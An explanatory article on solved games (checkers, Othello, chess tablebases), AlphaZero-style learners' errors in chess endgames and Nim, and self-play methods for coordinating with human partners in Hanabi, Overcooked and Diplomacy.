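In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and try to get four in a row. James Allen and Victor Allis solved the game independently in 1988. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column. Programs can now calculate the exact value of any position.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to label individually. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta used one program to build a database of endgame results and another to search forwards from the start of the game until its lines of play reached the database. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, reports that the team had computed 444 billion positions with up to eight pieces by 1993, and 13 trillion with up to ten by June 2003. The final database held 39 trillion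 positions in 237 gigabytes, according to IEEE Spectrum.

The forward search can skip most positions. To prove that one side can at least draw, it has to find only one good move for that side in each position, but it must check every reply. If both players always had ten moves and the game lasted ten turns, there would be 10 billion lines of play, but checking one player's strategy would mean following only 100,000 of them. The team needed such a proof for each side. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reported that Schaeffer announced in 2007, after 18 years of work, that perfect play leads to a draw. This is a weak solution, because positions outside the proof and the database remain unsolved.

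In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Hiroki Takizawa claims to have weakly solved Othello and found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as in checkers. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, roughly 20 million times as many as checkers. The claim is less secure than the checkers result because it rests on one author's computation, which no independent group appears to have repeated in full.

### How far chess tablebases reach

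An endgame tablebase strongly solves every chess position with a given small number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (2018) announced the first free seven-piece set, by Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man.

There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, some 90 times as many as with seven. *Op1*, from the chess website Lichess, describes a partial eight-piece table that Marc Bourzutschky computed and Lichess put online. It covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, which would lead to a seven-piece position already in the older tables, so Bourzutschky could solve these positions without computing the rest.

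The partial table takes up 63 tebibytes. It contains only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach in games. It shows that White was winning an endgame that Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew in 1976.

The complete eight-piece set is not yet practical to build. In May 2026, De Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, released a program that can in principle compute it on ordinary hardware. He estimated that the 2,520 tables would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes and called storage the main obstacle. One of his first tables, for four knights against two rooks, took less than six hours to compute, but the largest tables would be about 48 times bigger.

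### Checking the solutions

Nobody can read a proof with trillions of positions, so researchers check it by computer. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues report that others had independently verified important parts of their checkers proof, which they put online for anyone to test.

Tablebase authors can compare the results of programs written separately. De Man's table for four knights against two rooks had the same numbers of wins, draws and losses as Bourzutschky's. To keep the totals comparable, he left in some positions that can't occur in a real game, such as those where two knights give check at once. Matching totals are strong evidence against ordinary programming errors, but they wouldn't expose a mistake about the rules that both authors made.

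A program can also check that each position's label agrees with the labels one move later, but this check can miss errors in games where positions can repeat. Suppose the only move from position A leads to B, and the only move from B leads back to A. Labelling A as won and B as lost passes the check, even though the game never ends. The check becomes reliable if the table also stores the number of moves until the end, because each move towards the win must then reduce that number.

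### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) tested Leela Chess Zero on all non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces. They included only won and drawn positions where a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

They compared an early network, saved after 60 training updates, with a strong one from 2021. Each network chose moves both without search and with 400 search simulations. The table converts their mistake counts into rates per 100,000 positions. Both sides have a king in addition to the pieces listed.

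| Endgame | Early network alone | Early network with search | Strong network alone | Strong network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v. nothing | 4,537 | 151 | 58 | 0 |
| Queen v. nothing | 525 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v. nothing | 279 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. queen | 8,546 | 620 | 150 | 1.8 |
| Queen v. rook | 8,932 | 237 | 254 | 2.9 |
| Rook v. rook | 7,296 | 251 | 10 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 10,034 | 882 | 441 | 8.9 |
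| Pawn v. queen | 10,411 | 1,087 | 142 | 0.3 |
| Pawn v. rook | 11,663 | 1,099 | 240 | 3.6 |

Across all four-piece endgames, the strong network made a mistake in about one position in 430 on its own and one in 29,000 with search. The program was close to perfect here but still made errors in positions that a tablebase solves exactly.

The network did worse on rarer kinds of position. Only 3.4% of queen-against-rook positions are draws, and the strong network on its own made mistakes in 2% of these, compared with 0.15% of the won positions. Less training on the rarer positions would explain this, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often each kind occurred in training.

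Search occasionally made the choice worse. In one pawn endgame, the strong network ranked a winning pawn move first, but with up to 1,600 simulations the program chose a king move that only draws. The network had given the position after the king move a slightly higher value. With 2,700 or more simulations, the search was deep enough to find the win.

These error rates give every position equal weight, so they don't measure how often the program makes mistakes in real games. De Man points out in *Tablebase suggestion* (2026) that the best move in a random position is often a capture that wins material, whereas in real games the pieces usually defend each other. Random positions may therefore be easier in this respect, though they may also be less like the positions the network trained on.

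A move that keeps the theoretical result can still be a poor choice. In a drawn position, one move may give the opponent a difficult problem while another allows an easy draw, yet both are correct according to the tablebase. In a won position, a program could keep the win on every move but make no progress, and the game would end in a draw under the fifty-move rule. Haque and colleagues left open how often this would happen.

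Good endgame play is also weak evidence of good middlegame play. With four pieces on the board, a search often reaches checkmate or a simple draw, but with thirty it depends almost entirely on the network's estimates. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) describe a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions.

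### Perfect moves in one game of Chomp

Smaller solved games let researchers check a learner's play from the first move to the last. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero-style programs with exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp. It tests the standard method and a version with an auxiliary loss, which gives the network an additional training target besides the search's moves and the final result.

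In one game of Chomp on a 10-by-11 bar, the version with the auxiliary loss played both sides. The first player chose a winning move on all 12 of its turns, including nine where only one winning move existed, so the second player never had a winning position. A different second player could have led the game into positions where the program makes mistakes.

Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, which corresponds to a weak solution of the game. They call it an "expert" if it finds a best move in every position that can arise, which corresponds to a strong solution. A champion can steer the game towards positions it plays well, so it may not need to be an expert.

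### The winning rule in Nim

Zhou and Riis tested this distinction on Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901.

The solution uses an operation called exclusive-or. Write each heap's size in binary and look at each column separately. If a column contains an odd number of 1s, write 1 below it, and otherwise write 0. The result is called the nim-sum. For heaps of three, four and five:

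| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The player to move loses if the nim-sum is zero and wins otherwise. Here the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of three. This leaves heaps of one, four and five, whose nim-sum is zero.

The rule works for two reasons:

1. If the nim-sum is zero, any move changes at least one binary digit of one heap. That column then has an odd number of 1s, so the nim-sum is no longer zero.
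2. If the nim-sum is not zero, find its leftmost 1 and choose a heap with a 1 in that column. Flipping that heap's digits wherever the nim-sum has a 1 makes the heap smaller, so it is a legal move, and the new nim-sum is zero.

A player who follows the rule always leaves a nim-sum of zero. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the opponent can never take the last counter.

### Why Nim defeats the learner

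Each digit of the nim-sum depends on parity (whether a number is odd or even). Neural networks find parity hard to learn because seeing only part of the input gives no information about the answer. A partly covered chessboard still gives some idea of who is ahead, but covering a single heap in Nim can make it impossible to tell.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps started with consecutive odd numbers of counters, so the five-heap board had 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The five-heap network chose winning moves far more often than a random policy. This advantage was smaller with six heaps and almost disappeared with seven, although the seven-heap board has only 645,120 positions, fewer than any of the four-piece chess endgames above.

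The value network should give positive values to won positions and negative values to lost ones. It did so about 90% of the time in Nim with five heaps, more than 60% with six and about 50% with seven. But only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost, so a network that rated every position as won would also be right 90% of the time. The network's choice of moves is better evidence that it had learned something.

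Even with five heaps, the program had serious weaknesses. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the last heap. The network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight, which loses. Only about nine of more than 4 million search simulations tried the winning move. The value network correctly rated the position after taking eight as very bad, but the search still didn't find the winning move.

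At the starting position of the seven-heap game, the network gave all the moves similar probabilities and valued the resulting positions near zero. The exclusive-or rule gives three winning moves: taking three counters from the heap of 9, seven from the heap of 11, or eleven from the heap of 13. (Zhou and Riis's figure lists seven from the heap of 9 instead of three, which appears to be an error.) After more than 4 million simulations, the winning moves from the heaps of 11 and 13 had received only 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits.

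The programs' ratings against their own earlier versions generally rose, though the seven-heap program's levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. These ratings did not show how rarely the seven-heap network identified a winning move.

### Is parity the cause?

Two control experiments with five heaps support parity as the explanation. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. Trained the same way, the tables chose winning moves about twice as often as the networks, so much of the problem seems to come from the networks' difficulty in generalizing between positions.

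In the other, they gave each player their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves first, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This shows that the software worked, but it is weaker evidence about parity because the new game is also much easier in general.

The experiments leave open whether self-play can master Nim. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every network design or setting, and that they left several improved versions of AlphaZero untested. They used at most 100 simulations per move in training, far fewer than AlphaZero. Their network also read the heaps in order, although heap order doesn't matter in Nim. The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London.

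Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that a restricted type of network can't find the winning move in every position on boards of unlimited size. These networks have a fixed number of layers, a number of units that grows only polynomially with board size, and weights and thresholds from a fixed, bounded range. The limit arises because a few inputs are enough to activate any unit, but parity depends on every input.

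Riis's example has one heap of two and many heaps of one. If the number of single counters is even, the player must take both counters from the large heap, and if it is odd, the player must take only one. A learner can become a champion from one such starting position by memorizing its opening move, because every later move is forced. To become an expert, it must work out whether the number of single counters is odd or even. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks, whose weights are less restricted, so it doesn't prove that the programs in the earlier experiments had to fail.

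One way to overcome the limit is to show the network the previous position as well. Suppose a player has left heaps of one, four and five, with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the five to two. In binary, 101 becomes 010, so all three digits change. The player can restore the zero by changing the same three digits of another heap, turning the four into a three. This requires comparing only the changed heap with its previous size, but it works only if the previous nim-sum was zero.

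Riis tested the idea on Nim with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million examples labelled with correct replies. A network that saw the previous and current positions learned to return the nim-sum to zero, while one that saw only the current position rarely did so.

In another method, both players follow a fixed rule to the end of a simulated game. If each always takes one counter, the winner shows whether the total number of counters is odd or even, which gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Similar rules give the other digits. In a supervised experiment, networks trained to follow several such rules identified won and lost positions perfectly. Riis did not test whether self-play alone could discover either method.

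## Self-play agents with human partners

Self-play can also train agents for cooperative games. An agent trained this way often plays almost perfectly with a copy of itself but badly with a person, because the agent and the person have learned different ways of cooperating.

The problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because an equilibrium policy scores at least the minimax value on average against any opponent, including one from a training run that found a different equilibrium.

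When players share one score, self-play doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with a new partner. Two cars meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Both conventions are equilibria, and neither is better, but a driver who has learned one will crash into a driver who has learned the other. Self-play settles on one arbitrarily, and its results don't show that the other exists.

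A partner's mistakes matter more than an opponent's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the worst case and picks a move that should earn 3 points, but it gets 7 if the human replies badly. In the shared-score game, the agent picks a move that would earn 8 points with the right reply, but a bad reply leaves both players with 1, the worst possible result.

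### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a single choice. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both pull the same lever, each scores its value, and otherwise they score nothing.

In a game with ten levers, two agents score 1 if they both pull the same one of nine interchangeable levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and 0 otherwise. A self-play agent learns to pull one of the nine, say lever 3. Its copy does the same, so the pair scores 1. An agent from another training run has also settled on one of the nine, but it has only a 1 in 9 chance of matching, so the expected score is about 0.11. The two agents would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that both can single out. An algorithm that maximizes its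 score with a copy of itself will never choose that lever, because 0.9 is less than 1.

Cross-play is the score from pairing agents from separate training runs, or an agent with a person. An agent can score perfectly in self-play and still score close to zero in cross-play.

People would probably do better than 0.11 if the levers were numbered, since many would choose number 1. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points. The lever game was designed without them to test what agents can work out from the rules alone.

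### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' solution, other-play, trains an agent to do well with a partner that may have made the arbitrary choices differently. It looks for the policy that maximizes:

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

- π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and J is the team's expected score.
- φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the equal levers. The average gives every such relabelling the same weight.

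If the policy is to pull lever 3, a relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine levers with equal payoffs, so the average score is 1/9. Only one lever pays 0.9, so relabelling never moves it, and a policy of pulling it scores 0.9. Other-play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever in every training run.

In a larger game, the program gives each copy of the agent its own randomly relabelled version of the game during training. This works with any self-play algorithm, but someone has to supply the list of relabellings.

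### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team has to play cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of a limited supply of hints. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's matching cards. The game ends if the team plays three wrong cards.

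Experienced players infer more from a hint than its literal content. If two partners agree to give colour hints only for cards that are ready to play, "green" also means "play this". Self-play agents invent such conventions too, but theirs are arbitrary. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network's design and the random starting point. They began with SAD, a leading self-play method for Hanabi at the time. One variant also trained the network to predict whether each card was playable, which encourages it to rely on facts about the cards.

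| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. Other-play relies on the fact that swapping the card colours does not change the game. This rules out conventions that give different colours different meanings, but not every private convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are swapped.

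In a test of other-play with people, 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for teams with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% of games rather than 85%. When different people played identical decks with the two agents, the other-play team scored higher in 15 cases, lower in 3 and the same in 2.

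That is good evidence of an improvement over self-play, even with so few players, because the researchers chose a self-play agent with a high cross-play score for the comparison. The absolute score is less impressive, since a hand-coded program from 2017, designed to play with people, had averaged around 15.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead changes how agents interpret each other's moves. The agent chooses each move as if a fixed policy, usually random play, had made all the earlier moves and both players would play well from now on. A random player's hint reveals nothing beyond its literal content, so the agent can't build a private code on it. The agent can still learn to give useful hints, because it assumes its partner will act sensibly on the facts they reveal.

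A small game shows the difference. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn half a point.

- **Self-play** agents use the light as a code and score 10 with themselves. About half of the training runs learn that "on" means cat and half that it means dog, so agents from different runs score either +10 or −10.
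- **Off-belief learning** treats the light as if Alice had chosen at random, so it tells Bob nothing. Alice removes the barrier, and the team scores 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner trained the same way.
- **A best response to a random partner** ends the game for 1 point, because a partner who guesses at random would waste the information.

The method can also build conventions in a controlled way. In the first round of training, level 1, agents assume that past moves were random. In level 2, they assume that the level 1 policy chose those moves, and so on. A level 2 agent can infer, for example, that a partner who avoided an apparently good move probably had a reason not to make it. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has a unique solution, so separate training runs should reach the same policy.

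In Hanabi they tested this against a human clone, a network trained to imitate moves from games on an online board game site.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

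Level 1 scored nearly 21 points without any conventions. By level 4, the method matched other-play's score in self-play and scored about twice as high as other-play when paired with the clone. But the clone is only a stand-in for people, and it can't adapt to an unfamiliar partner. This test also gave teams zero for losing all their lives, whereas the board game club's teams kept their points.

The proof of uniqueness covers only games in which players take turns. Hu and colleagues suggest treating simultaneous moves as a sequence in which the second player can't see the first one's choice, but this would not solve the lever game. A second player who assumes that the first pulled a lever at random has a 1 in 10 chance of a match whichever lever it pulls, so it prefers the levers that pay 1, and the pair's average payoff is again 0.11.

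### Overcooked and models of people

Carroll and colleagues studied physical coordination with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers tested five kitchens, some with corridors so narrow that the cooks block each other and one where neither cook can make soup alone.

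The researchers compared self-play with two other methods. One trained a population of three agents together. The other trained a network to imitate people, using about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and then trained an agent to play well with that network.

Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human imitation earned significantly more than either of the others overall. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In some kitchens, the agent and its human partner did significantly better than two people playing together.

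Before the analysis, the researchers removed 41 games that were broken or in which the person was not trying to cooperate, often apparently because they wanted to see what the agent would do. With those games included, the lead over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only one and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually went round in one direction and kept bumping into the human until the human gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in tests with a simulated human.

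An imitation of a person behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so the agent might have benefited from being exposed to more situations rather than from the human data itself. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but did not rule it out.

### Fictitious co-play

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results in Overcooked from variety alone. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

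1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. Freeze all of these versions and train a new agent to play well with partners drawn from them.

Agents from separate self-play runs settle on different conventions, and earlier versions of those agents stand in for less skilled partners. All of these partners are frozen, so a new agent training with them has to learn to adapt to each one.

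The less skilled versions were essential. The table gives the average number of soups delivered with partners the agent had not played with before, across five kitchens.

| Partner | Trained with all saved versions | Trained only with fully trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Human imitation | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with more partners helped, but increasing the number beyond 32 added little. When paired with the human imitation, the agent delivered 8.4 soups after training with 4 self-play agents and their earlier versions, 10.6 after training with 32, and 10.8 after training with 128.

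In a study with 114 people, each playing 20 one-minute games, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model that imitated human players, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though only narrowly over the one trained with the imitation model (p = 0.047). One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck.

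The result makes it more plausible that variety explained much of the earlier benefit. It does not show that human data is useless, because the rival agent learned from a single model that imitated human play, and that model was based on less data than Carroll and colleagues had used. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

Varied training partners are not enough in some games. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents for Hanabi and found that this did not produce high cross-play scores. They point out that the method would also fail in the lever game, where self-play partners never choose the 0.9 lever. Coordination is easier in Overcooked because a game lasts hundreds of moves, so an agent can see which way its partner is walking and adjust.

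### Diplomacy: allies who are also rivals

The board game Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. All players give their units orders at the same time. A unit rarely succeeds alone, so players need others to support their attacks, and a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

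In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA uses one network to propose plausible ones and another to value the positions they lead to. It then calculates an approximate equilibrium among the proposals. During training, it also tries small changes to good orders, in case the proposal network has overlooked something better.

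In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked. It scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an agent trained to beat DORA won about 86% of games against its strongest version, much as the attackers did against KataGo.

The results were different in the full seven-player game. The table shows how one agent scored against six copies of another. If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human start" agent began with networks trained on human games and then improved by self-play.

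| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among the human-like players, while SearchBot did very badly among copies of DORA. The last two rows are the most informative because the two agents were trained by the same method and differed only in their random starting point. Each still did badly among copies of the other, which incompatible conventions can explain but lack of skill can't. Self-play did succeed against professionals in six-player poker, but that game gives players much less reason to cooperate.

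The agent that started from human play worked best when the researchers trained its order-proposing network only on human games and stopped self-play training early. More self-play would have made it play less like people.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

The follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), builds this restraint into the goal. Each player in the agent's calculations maximizes:

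expected score − λ × KL(π, τ)

The penalty works like the one in magnetic mirror descent, which keeps the policy close to a fixed policy, but here the fixed policy, τ, imitates human players. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from human play. Once the calculation converges, the probability of each option is proportional to its probability under τ multiplied by e^(Q/λ), where Q is the option's expected score.

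Suppose people choose option A 90% of the time and option B 10%, but B scores 0.1 more on average.

| λ | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

The policy copies people, including their mistakes, when λ is large and mostly ignores how people play when λ is small. Bakhtin and colleagues use a range of values to model the players, since some people play more conventionally than others. The agent plays with a low λ, so it looks for strong moves against opponents it predicts will behave like people. Self-play then trains the value network on games played this way.

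The resulting agent, Diplodocus, took part in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. In each game, one program played against six anonymous humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

In the full game, players also negotiate in writing. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that a language agents invented through self-play would almost certainly not be English. Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, therefore combined similar planning with a language model trained on messages from human games. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice its human opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

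### Can variety replace human data?

In Overcooked, variety among training partners can sometimes replace human data. A pool of self-play partners covers different routes around the kitchen and different levels of skill, but all of them are trained on the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a person may dislike onions and collect only tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent, which was trained with such a pool, added onions anyway and made the soup worthless. The paper concludes that the pool should include partners with preferences that lower the score. Without human data, though, a designer has to guess which preferences people will have.

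Other researchers have tried to make the partners' conventions more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only teams with the paper's own agent, CoMeDi, outscored the average for people paired with an expert human. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and comes from one kitchen.

More recent methods try to work out what kind of partner the agent has. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) introduced TALENTS, which learns a set of partner strategies and adapts to the one it seems to be facing. In a study with data from 119 people, TALENTS earned significantly higher team scores than two other agents, one of which was a best response to a population of partners. People also trusted TALENTS more than the best-response agent and found it more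 fluent to work with. A later paper on the same agent, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), added a harder test in which the partner's policy changes halfway through the game.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses a simpler method, training its agent with varied, suboptimal partners created by blocking parts of the game. With real people, the agent collided less often and received higher ratings for fluency. Human-agent teams still generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience of the game.

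Nearly all of these studies use a few small kitchens that the agent knows from training. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general habits, which would make self-play more useful. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that recent work has confirmed this, with a single self-play agent trained across many environments coping better with both new people and new environments. Their own method also varies the partners, and with new partners in new environments it outperformed the alternatives they tested.

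No comparable result exists for Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that methods without human data had shown some success in simplified settings but had not proved competitive with people in large cooperative games. This is partly because Diplomacy is a larger game. Thirty-two self-play partners can cover most of the ways to move around a small kitchen. In Diplomacy, two runs of DORA learned incompatible ways of playing, and neither matched how people play.
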